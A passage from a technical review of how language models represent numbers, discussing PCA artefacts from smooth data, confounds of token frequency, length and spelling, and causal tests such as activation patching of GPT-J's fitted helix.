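A random walk is a better null hypothesis for ordered data than an unordered set, as *The purposeful drunkard* argues. Smooth surrogates match the data more closely still. These are random vectors whose similarity falls with the distance between their numbers, as it does for the real vectors. To build them, one averages the dot products of the centred number vectors over all pairs at each distance and fits a smoothly falling curve to the averages. Each coordinate of a surrogate set is a random sequence with that curve as its covariance. Running the same PCA on a thousand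 surrogate sets shows how large a second component, or how round a loop, smoothness alone would produce.

A test for periodicity needs surrogates built from the fitted curve rather than the raw averages. If numbers 10 apart are unusually similar, the raw averages have a bump at distance 10, and surrogates built from them would repeat the periodicity that the researcher wants to test. The raw averages are the right choice when the researcher is looking for features that depend on where a number lies, such as a jump at 100.

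On a smooth sequence with two ends, the scores on component $k$ cross zero about $k$ times, and components with more crossings hold less variance. If a component crosses zero often but holds a lot of variance, smoothness alone does not explain it. In the earlier example of a wide gap between odd and even digits, the scores on the first component changed sign at every digit, yet it held 76 per cent of the variance.

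A true circle needs two components with the same frequency and nearly equal variance, a quarter of a cycle apart. An arch has half a cycle on one component and a full cycle on the next, and in the random-walk case the first has about four times as much variance as the second. Comparing the components' frequencies and variances could help determine whether the rough circle in *Gemma 3 270M's Digit Embeddings* is a cycle or an arch.

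The most decisive check is to change the range of numbers. For $n$ consecutive numbers, the harmonics have periods of about $2n$, $n$ and $2n/3$, so the periods grow with the range. They are about 200, 100 and 67 for the numbers 0 to 99, and twice as long for 0 to 199. A wave tied to decimal notation keeps its period. The Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 pass this test because they stay the same over ranges of different lengths. The period of 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe in GPT-J is harder to judge because it coincides with the second harmonic over 0 to 99. Confirming it requires a range several times as long.

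### A helix in nuclear physics

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, considered whether phantom oscillations could explain their number embeddings. They trained small transformer-like networks, not language models, to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks learned a vector for each number. In the first three principal components, the vectors formed a helix in roughly numerical order, and proton numbers also split into odd and even.

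The first of their two reasons to trust the components was that the network's predictions needed only a few of them. When the researchers set all but the leading components of the vectors to zero and passed the result through the rest of the network, the predictions kept most of their accuracy. This shows that the leading components matter to the predictions, but a harmonic can matter too. In a random walk, the first 12 components hold about 95 per cent of the variance, so keeping only those would preserve most of any smooth sequence.

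Their second reason was that the components had richer structure than phantom oscillations would. The odd/even split supports this well because it has a period of 2, the shortest possible, and appears in the third component, where a smooth sequence would have a slow wave. The split also has a physical cause. Protons and neutrons tend to pair up, so many nuclear properties depend on whether their numbers are odd or even.

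We can infer little about the helix from the split, however, because the helix's slow turns could be harmonics of a single continuum. Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, so a good fit is less surprising. They then altered the helix and observed how the network's predictions of binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus apart, changed. Stretching the helix shifted the predictions by a roughly constant amount, and widening it sharpened their arcs. The predictions therefore depend on the shape of the curve, but they would also depend on it if the curve were a single bent number line.

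Better evidence comes from networks without a helix. The helix appeared only when binding energy was among the training targets, although training on other targets also partly ordered the numbers. Networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lacked the helix, even though they predicted about as well and their number vectors still formed a continuous curve. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee a helix in these networks. But the researchers judged the shapes by eye, and the networks may have differed in how far apart two numbers could be and still have similar vectors. The paper doesn't include a comparison with smooth surrogates, which would separate the two explanations, so it remains undecided whether the helix is a separate feature, as the odd/even split is.

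### Turning points in a path through training

The same waves appear in a sequence of checkpoints instead of numbers. A researcher might collect the vector for "7" at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, run PCA on the 100 vectors and find that the path reverses direction along the second component halfway through the checkpoints. A vector that drifted at random would reverse there too, so the reversal alone doesn't show that the model built one structure and then replaced it.

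Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this prediction with the training of the image classifier ResNet-50-v2 over 150,000 steps. Its components followed the random-walk pattern, except that the first held much more variance than predicted. They attribute the excess to drift, a steady movement in one direction. In a long random walk with drift, the first component captures the drift and the others behave as they would without it.

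*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) applies PCA to 51 checkpoints of a transformer without centring them, on the grounds that centring would remove the drift, and finds that one direction dominates. But centring subtracts the same vector from every checkpoint, so it can't remove a trend. Skipping it also raises the share of the variance that the first component would hold without drift. For a driftless random walk measured from its starting point, that share is 81 per cent. A dominant direction is evidence of drift only if its share clearly exceeds that figure.

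Small differences in timing can produce another false stage. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes the effect in brain recordings. If neuron $i$ follows a common signal $z(t)$ with a small time shift $\tau_i$, its activity is approximately

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of its response. PCA can then find a second component that follows $z'(t)$, the slope of the signal. The coordinates of a number vector could behave in the same way. If they all follow one S-shaped learning curve, some slightly ahead of others, the second component rises and falls around the steepest part of the curve. It would look like a temporary structure, although every coordinate made the same single change.

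Turning points can nevertheless mark real stages. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from a few examples. Each model saw either a fixed set of 1 to 32,768 rules or an unlimited supply. Models trained on intermediate numbers of rules first approached a general method that also works on new rules, then specialised in the rules they had seen. The researchers ran one PCA on the outputs of all the models at 2,203 checkpoints. In it, the paths of the intermediate models bent towards the general method before turning away.

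They warn that such a bend could be a Lissajous artefact and trust it only because it matches a separate measurement. Each model's error on new rules should be lowest when the model is closest to the general method. This minimum came at about step 9,200 with 64 rules, 14,700 with 128 and 34,400 with 512, and the turns on the second component coincided with these minima. An artefact of smoothness would not be expected to track the error across models.

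Carroll and colleagues also found that using only evenly spaced checkpoints gave considerably different curves from using logarithmically spaced ones. They interpret the first component as development time, which advances quickly when the model changes quickly and stalls when it doesn't. A reader commenting on *The purposeful drunkard* goes further and suggests that when training has distinct stages, the turn tends to fall at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the middle training step. The reader had only a partial proof and advised caution.

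For number vectors, the independent measurement could be the order of held-out numbers or the kappa of a last-digit probe at the same checkpoints. If a path turns at step 4,000 and neither measure changes near that step, the turn isn't evidence of a new stage in the model's representation of numbers.

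## Ruling out frequency, spelling and number length

Number vectors can pass the tests for chance order and smooth-data artefacts and still have structure that reflects something other than value. A number's frequency in text, its length in digits and the digits it shares with other numbers all vary with its value, so a model that learned only these properties could still have lines, clusters and periods among its number vectors.

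### How text statistics imitate number

Small numbers are more common than large ones. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* counts about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. The frequency $f(n)$ falls roughly as a power of the number:

$$f(n)\propto n^{-0.77},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log f(n)=\text{constant}-0.77\log n .$$

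On this frequency curve, the difference in log frequency between two numbers is always 0.77 times the difference in their logarithms. If a model arranges tokens along some direction by log frequency, the numbers will therefore form a compressed number line there, even if the model has no information about quantity. For the same reason, representational similarity analysis can't separate frequency from quantity as explanations on this curve.

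From 1 to 999, the number of digits correlates with value at 0.50 and with the logarithm of value at 0.80. Representations that only group numbers by length, into three clusters with no order inside them, can therefore look like a compressed number line.

Spelling produces two patterns that resemble numerical structure. Numbers such as 12 and 22 share their last digit, which produces a period of 10, and numbers such as 12 and 13 share their first, which makes neighbours similar. Suppose a model records only which digit is in each place, with no order among the digits. For the numbers from 100 to 999, the count of places in which two numbers differ still correlates with numerical distance at 0.27, because two numbers with the same first digit are at most 99 apart.

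| Property | As a line | As clusters | As a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Small numbers at one end, large ones crowded at the other | Round numbers apart from their neighbours | 10, 5 and 2, from round and even numbers |
| Length | Steps at 10 and 100 | One-, two- and three-digit numbers | None |
| Shared digits | Similarity that falls with distance | Blocks with the same first digit | 10 from the last digit, 100 from the last two |

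A frequency effect can grow during training, as a number line would. Suppose each occurrence of a token moves its vector a small, fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards a shared position. With the frequencies above, the vector for the number $n$ has moved a fraction $1-\exp(-t\,n^{-0.77})$ of the way by time $t$.

| Time $t$ | "1" | "10" | "100" | "1000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
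| 10 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The numbers spread out in order and later move back together. This looks like a number line forming and dissolving, although nothing in the process depends on the numbers' values. Real embeddings are more complicated, but Papadimitriou and Prince found that frequency structure increased gradually in Pythia, which shows that such effects do build up over training.

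### Frequency and the spacing of the number line

Frequency effects can look like compression, but frequency may also cause compression. According to efficient coding theory from neuroscience, a system with limited precision does best by representing common values more precisely. If the frequency of a number $n$ falls roughly as $1/n$, this produces roughly logarithmic spacing. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* reports that its counts are consistent with this account but describes the evidence as correlational because the study did not alter the frequencies.

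Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted how often each integer from 0 to 10,000 appears in four documented training corpora and fitted a power law to each corpus (*Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, ICML workshop, 2026). For nine base models trained on these corpora, they used PCA to project hidden states onto a one-dimensional number line and estimated how compressed it was. The number line was less compressed when frequency in the training corpus fell less steeply as integers got larger. Models with less compressed lines also compared numbers more accurately.

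Awad and colleagues call this evidence correlational too. The models share four corpora, so the steepness of the frequency curve takes only four values, and the effective sample is smaller than nine. Even a perfect match between the predicted order of the corpora and their order by compression would occur by chance one time in 24. Corpora with more large numbers may also contain more mathematics or code, which could change the number line independently of number frequency. Showing that frequency causes compression would require training models on texts that differ only in how often each number occurs.

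Frequency is also related to how much a number's hidden states vary between sentences. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences and measured how widely the number's five vectors scatter around their average. In three models with seven to eight billion parameters, scatter had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with corpus frequency. The fitted curves imply that scatter along the magnitude axis, taken as the first principal component of the averages, falls by 44 to 77 per cent from 1 to 1,000.

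Cacioli suggests that frequent numbers have more varied representations because they occur in more varied contexts. But frequency and value put these 26 numbers in nearly the same order, and the study doesn't estimate their separate effects. The variation in representations can also distort the apparent spacing between numbers. An average over five sentences keeps about a fifth of the variance specific to each number and sentence, which pushes the averages of small numbers further apart than those of large ones and looks like extra compression. The effect is probably slight here because the sentences gave consistent results, but averaging over more sentences would reduce it.

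### Training on altered text

The best evidence on what frequency can and can't produce comes from Fu and colleagues, who retrained the transformer described earlier several times from scratch, removing different information each time. They then repeated the last-digit probe on its number embeddings. The table gives Cohen's kappa in per cent at $T=10$.

| Training condition | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
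| At most eight number tokens in view | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two number tokens in view | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| At most one number token in view | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency alone | chance |

To limit the number tokens in view, the researchers changed the attention mask, which determines the earlier tokens a model can draw on at each position. They left the text unchanged. In the strictest version, they cut each sequence midway between successive number tokens, and the model could use nothing outside the current segment. For the short contexts, they cut at fixed intervals instead.

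The swapped version keeps all the words in place but replaces each sequence's numbers with a run of consecutive number tokens from elsewhere in the corpus. A "12" is still likely to precede a "13", but it no longer appears with its usual surrounding words. The resampled version replaces every number token with one drawn at random, preserving only the overall frequency of each number.

Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained in every condition. The raw token counts have the same spikes, yet a probe given only a number's count predicts its last digit no better than chance. A spike is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about numbers beyond their frequencies. Separable last digits are better evidence, because frequency alone did not produce them in this experiment.

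*FoNE*, which proposes number embeddings built from Fourier features, argues that ordinary number embeddings primarily reflect frequency. This may be true of the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained, whose spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, but it doesn't explain the transformer's kappa of 85.4 per cent.

It is harder to say how much each kind of information other than frequency contributes. When a segment contains only one number token, the surrounding words still give a kappa of 45.0 per cent, and the preceding token alone gives 40.6. But such a segment is also short, so the drop from 85.4 to 45.0 reflects lost context as well as lost links between numbers. The limit on number tokens also separates the pieces of longer numbers. The Llama-3 tokeniser splits "2024" into "202" and "4", and the strictest limit puts them in different segments.

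Fu and colleagues probed for remainders, so these experiments don't show whether a number line would survive the same changes. The resampled text would also be a good control when testing for a number line. A model trained on it can learn how frequent each number is but nothing else that distinguishes one number from another, so any systematic order among its number vectors must come from frequency. Researchers who train their own models could train a second model on resampled text, starting from the same random weights, and compare the two at every checkpoint.

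### Representations that follow spelling

How directly spelling affects token embeddings depends on the tokenizer. If "137" is a single token, the model receives an ID that doesn't reveal the three digits, so it has to learn from context that "137" and "138" are similar. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the model receives the spelling as input.

Either kind of model may represent numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva, in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined Llama 3 8B's errors on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers differed from the correct total by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If the correct answer was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834.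 Noise in a representation of quantity should instead produce answers close in value to the correct one.

The model also compared pairs of numbers that differ in a single digit. It was right for 94 per cent of pairs that differ in the last digit, 97 per cent that differ in the tens and 92 per cent that differ in the hundreds. A model that compares quantities should do best on pairs that differ in the hundreds, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

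Levy and Geva also trained their circular probes to read the digits that numbers up to 2,000 have in other bases. This is a useful control because changing the base changes the digits but not the values. Averaged over layers from the third upwards, the base 10 probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. The probes reached 67 and 72 per cent in base 5, and at most 16 per cent in every other base. Small bases are harder because they need more digits (11 in base 2 for a number near 2,000) and a single mistake counts as failure. But bases 9 and 11, like base 10, need at most four digits, and the probes scored only 7 to 12 per cent there.

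These results are strong evidence for decimal digit representations but don't rule out a number line. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the models may hold several redundant representations. Memorised sums can't explain the model's arithmetic. It correctly answered about half of the sums of seven two-digit numbers, although there are around $10^{14}$ such problems, far more than any training text could contain.

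Marjieh and colleagues collected similarity ratings that show how strongly the spelling and value of numbers each influence language models' judgments. They had six models rate every pair of integers from 0 to 999, and in some prompts they marked the numbers as integers with "int()" or as text with "str()". Comparing the average fits for edit distance, logarithmic distance, and both together gives the share of variance in the ratings that each distance explains and the other doesn't.

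| Prompt | Both distances | Only logarithmic | Only edit | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 73% | 51% | 12% | 10% |
| "int()" | 72% | 56% | 8% | 8% |
| "str()" | 62% | 31% | 21% | 10% |

Marking the numbers as integers reduced the influence of spelling without eliminating it. When the researchers wrote the same integers in base 4, the share that edit distance explains by itself in Llama-3.1-70B rose from 11 to 37 per cent, while the share for logarithmic distance fell from 78 to 34 per cent. A representation of value alone would give the same similarities in both bases, provided the model can read base 4.

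In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes could predict both logarithmic distance and edit distance from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The logarithmic-distance probe distinguished the two more clearly. Its output correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.39 with edit distance, while the edit-distance probe's output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with logarithmic distance. The researchers held out pairs of numbers rather than individual numbers, so a probe could have learned something about individual numbers in training.

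In models that produce embeddings for search, spelling appears to matter more than numerical value. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compares the similarity of embedded number strings with their edit distance and their numerical proximity, and finds that similarity is more closely related to edit distance. The difference was especially large in Google's embeddinggemma-300m, so the problem persists in at least one recent model.

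### Adjusting for frequency, length and spelling

The simplest statistical control is a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together once one removes what a third predicts about each. Let $x$ be the numbers' scores on a component, $y$ the logarithms of their values and $z$ their rarity, meaning log frequency with its sign reversed. Then

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} .$$

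A high partial correlation can still come entirely from frequency if the counts are inaccurate. Suppose the scores follow true rarity exactly, and true rarity correlates at 0.95 with both log value and measured rarity, with independent errors. The scores then also correlate at 0.95 with log value and measured rarity, which correlate with each other at 0.90. The partial correlation between score and log value, controlling for measured rarity, is 0.69, although value has no effect of its own.

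The counts should therefore match what the model processed in training. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) splits the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was also trained, into words at white space and counts every integer with fewer than seven digits. That method suits a study of whole numbers in questions, but it can miss the "7" in "(7)" or "7%", and it doesn't count a "7" that the tokeniser has split from the end of a longer number. All of these occurrences update the same embedding, so running the model's own tokeniser over its training text gives better counts for studying embeddings. A regression should also allow the effect of frequency to be nonlinear, as in the example of vectors approaching a common position.

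One can regress the pairwise distances between number vectors on differences in log value, log frequency and length, together with edit distance. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* does this for value and length, and value accounted for far more of the variance, as described earlier. The paper treats the result as evidence that digit-wise structure is secondary. But length doesn't determine which digits a number contains, so the comparison doesn't control for the shared digits that Levy and Geva describe. The paper's 26 numbers are also mostly round, and 5, 50 and 500 share a digit despite being far apart in value.

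The paper controls for frequency by pairing each number with a noun of similar probability. Distances between the nouns' vectors correlated with differences in meaning (0.41 to 0.66) but only weakly with differences in frequency (0.04 to 0.17). Frequency therefore doesn't automatically order tokens in the layers tested. It could still matter more among numbers, because nouns differ so much in meaning that a modest frequency effect would be hard to see among them.

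A significance test should shuffle labels only among numbers of the same length and similar frequency. This tests for value more specifically than shuffling all the labels, but it works only if these groups contain numbers that are far apart in value.

### Matched numbers and other notations

Using only three-digit numbers can avoid some of these adjustments, because it removes differences in length and reduces differences in frequency. Under the power law above, frequency falls by a factor of about 200 from 1 to 999, but only by a factor of six from 100 to 999. A number line that only separates numbers by length will disappear in this range.

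Round numbers help separate value from the remaining frequency differences. For example, 500 is far more common than 499 or 501 but almost equal to them in value. If 500 lies between them along a component, the component probably follows value, but if it lies among smaller, equally common numbers, frequency is the better explanation.

Matching number pairs on edit distance separates value from spelling. Each pair in the table differs only in the hundreds digit, so the edit distance is always 1, but the expected similarity within each pair depends on how the model represents numbers.

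| Pair | Difference in value | Unordered digits | A circle for each digit | Number line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 and 252 | 100 | Equal | Most similar | Most similar |
| 152 and 652 | 500 | Equal | Least similar | Less similar |
| 152 and 952 | 800 | Equal | Similar again | Least similar |

Pairs such as 199 and 200 test the opposite case, because they are neighbours with no digit in common. Marjieh and colleagues combined both kinds of pair in triplets. For the target 331, one option is 231, which shares two digits but is 100 away, and the other is 357, which shares only one digit but is 26 away. They used such triplets to ask models which of two concentrations was closer to a required one. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong one in 37 per cent of three-digit cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for GPT-4o. The same triplets would work for vectors. At each checkpoint, one could test whether the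 vector for 331 is closer to that for 357 or 231, and measure how often the closer vector belongs to the number closer in value.

Number words provide a further check on spelling and length. "Eight" and "nine" contain no digits, and "three" has more letters than "nine" although it is the smaller number. If a direction fitted to numerals also orders the words, shared digits can't explain the result. The words must come from outside the fitted set, and longer ones need care because "seventeen" contains "seven". *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) uses two numerical notations instead. It reports that one linear projection recovers the logarithm of a number's size from both ordinary numerals, such as 580, and scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². Here the scientific notation is longer although its value is smaller, so the result is good evidence against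 both length and spelling as the whole explanation.

Switching from digits to number words does little to rule out frequency. Small numbers are more common than large ones in both forms, so a direction that encodes frequency could put both in numerical order.

### When the confounds can't be separated

Statistical adjustment fails when a confound is almost perfectly correlated with numerical value. If log frequency and log value correlate at −0.95, it takes about ten times as many numbers to estimate the separate effect of value as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. At −0.99, it takes about fifty times as many.

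Value and frequency are hardest to separate for the single digits. Under Benford's law, a number starts with the digit $d$ with probability $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$, and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* finds that leading digits in web text follow this law to within one or two percentage points. For the digits 1 to 9, the logarithm of this probability correlates with the logarithm of the digit at −0.999. Digits in other places are more evenly distributed, which weakens the relation for total counts, but nine or ten tokens are still far too few to distinguish an order by value from an order by frequency. If the digit embeddings of Pythia-160M line up by value, their order alone can't show whether the model represents quantity or frequency.

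Adjusting for frequency also raises a problem that testing more numbers would not solve. If efficient coding is right, frequency affects the spacing of a number line that still represents value. Adjusting for frequency would then remove part of the structure under study, so a low partial correlation would not show that the order was spurious. No correlation from a single model can distinguish this case from one where the model orders tokens by frequency and the numbers line up only because frequency tracks value. Training a model on text with altered frequencies could distinguish the two. For example, researchers could make large numbers as common as small ones without changing the contexts they appear in. A number line that represents value should keep its order in such a model, even if its spacing changes.

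## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A number line or circle that passes the controls for chance, smoothness and frequency may still have no effect on the model's output. A probe can read directions in a hidden state that don't affect the next layer. If a layer multiplies a hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, moving $h$ a distance $\delta$ along a direction $v$ changes the result by $\delta Wv$, which is zero when $Wv=0$. The ten digits' output embeddings span nine dimensions after centring, so in a model with a width of 3,840, a number line or circle in the other 3,831 dimensions of the last hidden state can't affect which digit scores highest.

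An intervention directly tests whether the model uses the structure. Researchers change a number's vector along the supposed number direction while the model runs, then check whether the answers change by the predicted amount.

### The procedure

Suppose that consecutive numbers lie a distance $s$ apart along a direction $v$ of length 1. To turn the number $n$ into $m$, one changes the hidden state at the number's token to

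$$h'=h+(m-n)\,s\,v$$

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. On a circle of period $T$, one instead rotates the vector in the circle's plane by an angle of $2\pi(m-n)/T$. If the model adds with the number line, moving the "3" in "3 + 4 =" by two units should change the answer from 7 to 9, and moving it by three units should give 10. A circle of period 10 predicts only the last digit. An intervention that merely damages the arithmetic would cause errors without this regular shift.

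One can also copy the coordinates from another prompt. Let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the supposed number subspace, and let $h_b$ and $h_d$ be the hidden states for 3 and 5. The swap

$$h_b'=h_b+RR^\top(h_d-h_b)$$

changes the coordinates inside the subspace and nothing outside it. Ablation replaces these coordinates with their average over all the numbers. A swap tests whether the subspace is enough to change the answer, and ablation tests whether the model needs it.

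PCA sets the sign of a direction arbitrarily, but the sign matters when intervening along that direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an early version of its code that ignored the sign and always pushed features in the positive direction. In a model with tied embeddings, researchers should change the hidden state rather than the number's row in the embedding matrix, because changing the row also alters that number's logit.

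### Comparisons

Any large enough change to a hidden state can change the model's answer, so the experiment has to be repeated with changes of the same size in random directions. Drawing these directions from the whole space makes the control too weak, because most of each change then lies along directions in which hidden states barely vary. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) instead draws its random subspaces from the principal components of the model's hidden states. For ablation in a vision network, *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses a control that removes random subspaces with as many dimensions as the number subspace.

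A PCA subspace with the same dimension as the proposed structure is a harder baseline to beat, because no other subspace of that size captures more of the variance. If a nine-dimensional number structure changes the model's answers no more than the first nine principal components do, its effect may only reflect how much of the vector it reproduces.

Testing the same intervention on an unrelated task shows whether its effect is specific to numbers. For example, shifting the model's representations along a number line should not change which verb form it chooses. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which disabling a small set of neurons sharply reduced arithmetic performance but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

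In a finer comparison, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) takes neurons that appear to handle one digit position in a sum and replaces their values with those from a different sum. For example, 123 + 456 is 579 and 123 + 562 is 685. Transferring only the values of the hundreds neurons from the second sum to the first should make 679 more likely. The study also checks that the other five mixtures of the two answers' digits do not become more likely.

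### What a null result can mean

If ablating a direction doesn't change the model's answers, the model may not use that direction, or it may hold the same information elsewhere. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, avoids ablation because several features can carry the same information, and the model can recover what is missing at one token from another.

Arithmetic has this kind of redundancy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neurons in Llama3-8B that respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and raise the logits of matching answers. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the matching problems by only 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent. They say this is partly because several unrelated patterns support each answer.

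The estimated direction may also be wrong. In the earlier example of ten digits with a slope of 3, the first principal component ordered the digits almost perfectly but pointed 46 degrees away from the true number line. A push along that component would move a vector along the true line by only 0.70 times the length of the push. Ablating the component from hidden states that were not used to compute it would leave a number line with 71 per cent of its original spacing.

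Sometimes an intervention has little effect because it is applied at too late a layer. In GPT-J, the attention heads that copy the two numbers of a sum to the last token are mostly in layers 9 to 14, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark. Changing a number's representation at its own token after those layers would have little effect on the answer, even if the model had used the changed direction in earlier layers.

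Juan and colleagues show that an effect can also appear one token later than expected. They studied Gemma4-12B-it, which writes numbers one digit at a time. In layer 43 of 48, they trained a 22-dimensional subspace so that swapping its coordinates between two problems would swap the answers. Thirteen of these dimensions lie outside the nine that distinguish the digits' output embeddings. When two answers shared their first digit, swapping only those 13 left that digit in place, with a probability of 0.965. But the next digit changed to match the other answer in 77.6 per cent of cases, an effect that measuring only the first digit would have missed.

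The same study suggests that circles matter more in some models than in others. Within the subspace, the 11 directions that best matched Fourier waves recovered 84 per cent of the full effect in Llama3.1-8B but only 23 per cent in Gemma. Even in Llama, periodic directions don't always control the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used Fourier probes to steer a Llama model's answers to questions about months. Steering worked well on average, but it needed an extra scaling factor and largely failed on some prompts, such as "Three months after January".

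### The helix experiment

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the line and circles that they had found in its hidden states. They combined them into one formula, which they call a generalised helix:

$$h_a\approx C\,B(a)^\top,\qquad B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big].$$

Linear regression on the first 100 principal components gives a matrix $C$ that combines nine functions of the number $a$ to approximate the number's 4,096-dimensional hidden state.

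The test is a form of activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with one from elsewhere. For example, while the model processes "57 + 30 =", the researchers replace the hidden state for 57 with the helix approximation for 12. They then measure how much the logit of 42, the answer to 12 + 30, rises. They average this rise over 100 pairs of prompts, using only problems that GPT-J solves correctly.

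They compared the helix with four alternatives: the real hidden state for 12, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in $a$. The table gives the average rise in the logit at the best layer for each.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Real hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
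| $a-23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| $a/5$, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86 per cent of the effect of the real hidden state, compared with 74 per cent for PCA. The helix still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in the other 20. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no comparable effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. Ablating the helix dimensions hurt addition about as much as ablating the whole hidden state, although ablating a random nine-dimensional subspace would have been a more informative comparison.

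This is strong evidence that GPT-J adds with something close to the fitted curve, but weaker evidence that it uses a number line. The circles alone recover 82 per cent, so the line adds little. The circle of period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 a different position, so it partly duplicates the line, and their contributions are hard to separate.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that representing numbers on circles makes addition more reliable. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

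PCA beat the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J probably uses other structure for those tasks. The measure also counts any rise in the correct answer's logit, even if the wrong answer's logit rises just as much. This weakness shows in the row for $a \bmod 2$, where a ninth-degree polynomial recovers 0.88 of the 0.98 even though it changes direction at most eight times and so can't follow the alternation of odd and even numbers from 0 to 99. The weakness is unlikely to explain the addition result, because the shuffled helix failed.

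The patching results for individual numbers also held in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. A helix fitted to the answer at the last token had a weaker effect in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this model uses additional methods.

### Correcting imprecise vectors

If a model relies on a sinusoidal pattern for arithmetic, moving a badly placed number's embedding closer to the pattern should reduce the model's errors. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* tests this on the four numbers that its sinusoidal probe misread in the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The researchers froze the probe and adjusted only these four embeddings until the probe read them better. On problems with one of the four as an input or as the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent for addition and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent for multiplication.

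The improvement in addition is substantial, but the researchers call the experiment's scale anecdotal. They report no comparison with other changes of the same size, such as moving each embedding towards the average number embedding. That comparison would show whether the sinusoidal pattern matters or whether making an unusual vector more typical is enough to improve addition.

Štefánik and colleagues applied a similar correction to hidden states in three models. When a model got a multiplication or division problem wrong, they mixed its hidden state with a vector that their probe decoded as the correct answer. This fixed up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and 42 per cent of division errors, depending on the layer.

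These figures show that later layers can use an answer encoded in sinusoidal form, but not that the models calculate better with cleaner representations, because the added vector already contains the answer. The figures are also optimistic because they use the best mixing strength for each layer and operation. The experiment steered only wrong answers, so it can't show how many correct answers the same steering would make wrong.

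### Faster learning as indirect evidence

Fu and colleagues compared two of their pre-trained transformers without changing any vectors by hand. The model trained on the original text has separable last-digit classes, while the one trained on resampled numbers doesn't. The researchers fine-tuned both on 6-digit and 9-digit addition and tested them on 5,000 problems as training progressed. The model with separable classes learned both tasks much faster.

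This result fits the idea that separable classes help with addition, but the models also differ in many other ways. The second model never saw a number in a meaningful context, so it had no chance to learn counting sequences, dates or written sums. Its attention layers may also have learned to ignore numbers. Any of these differences could slow it down.

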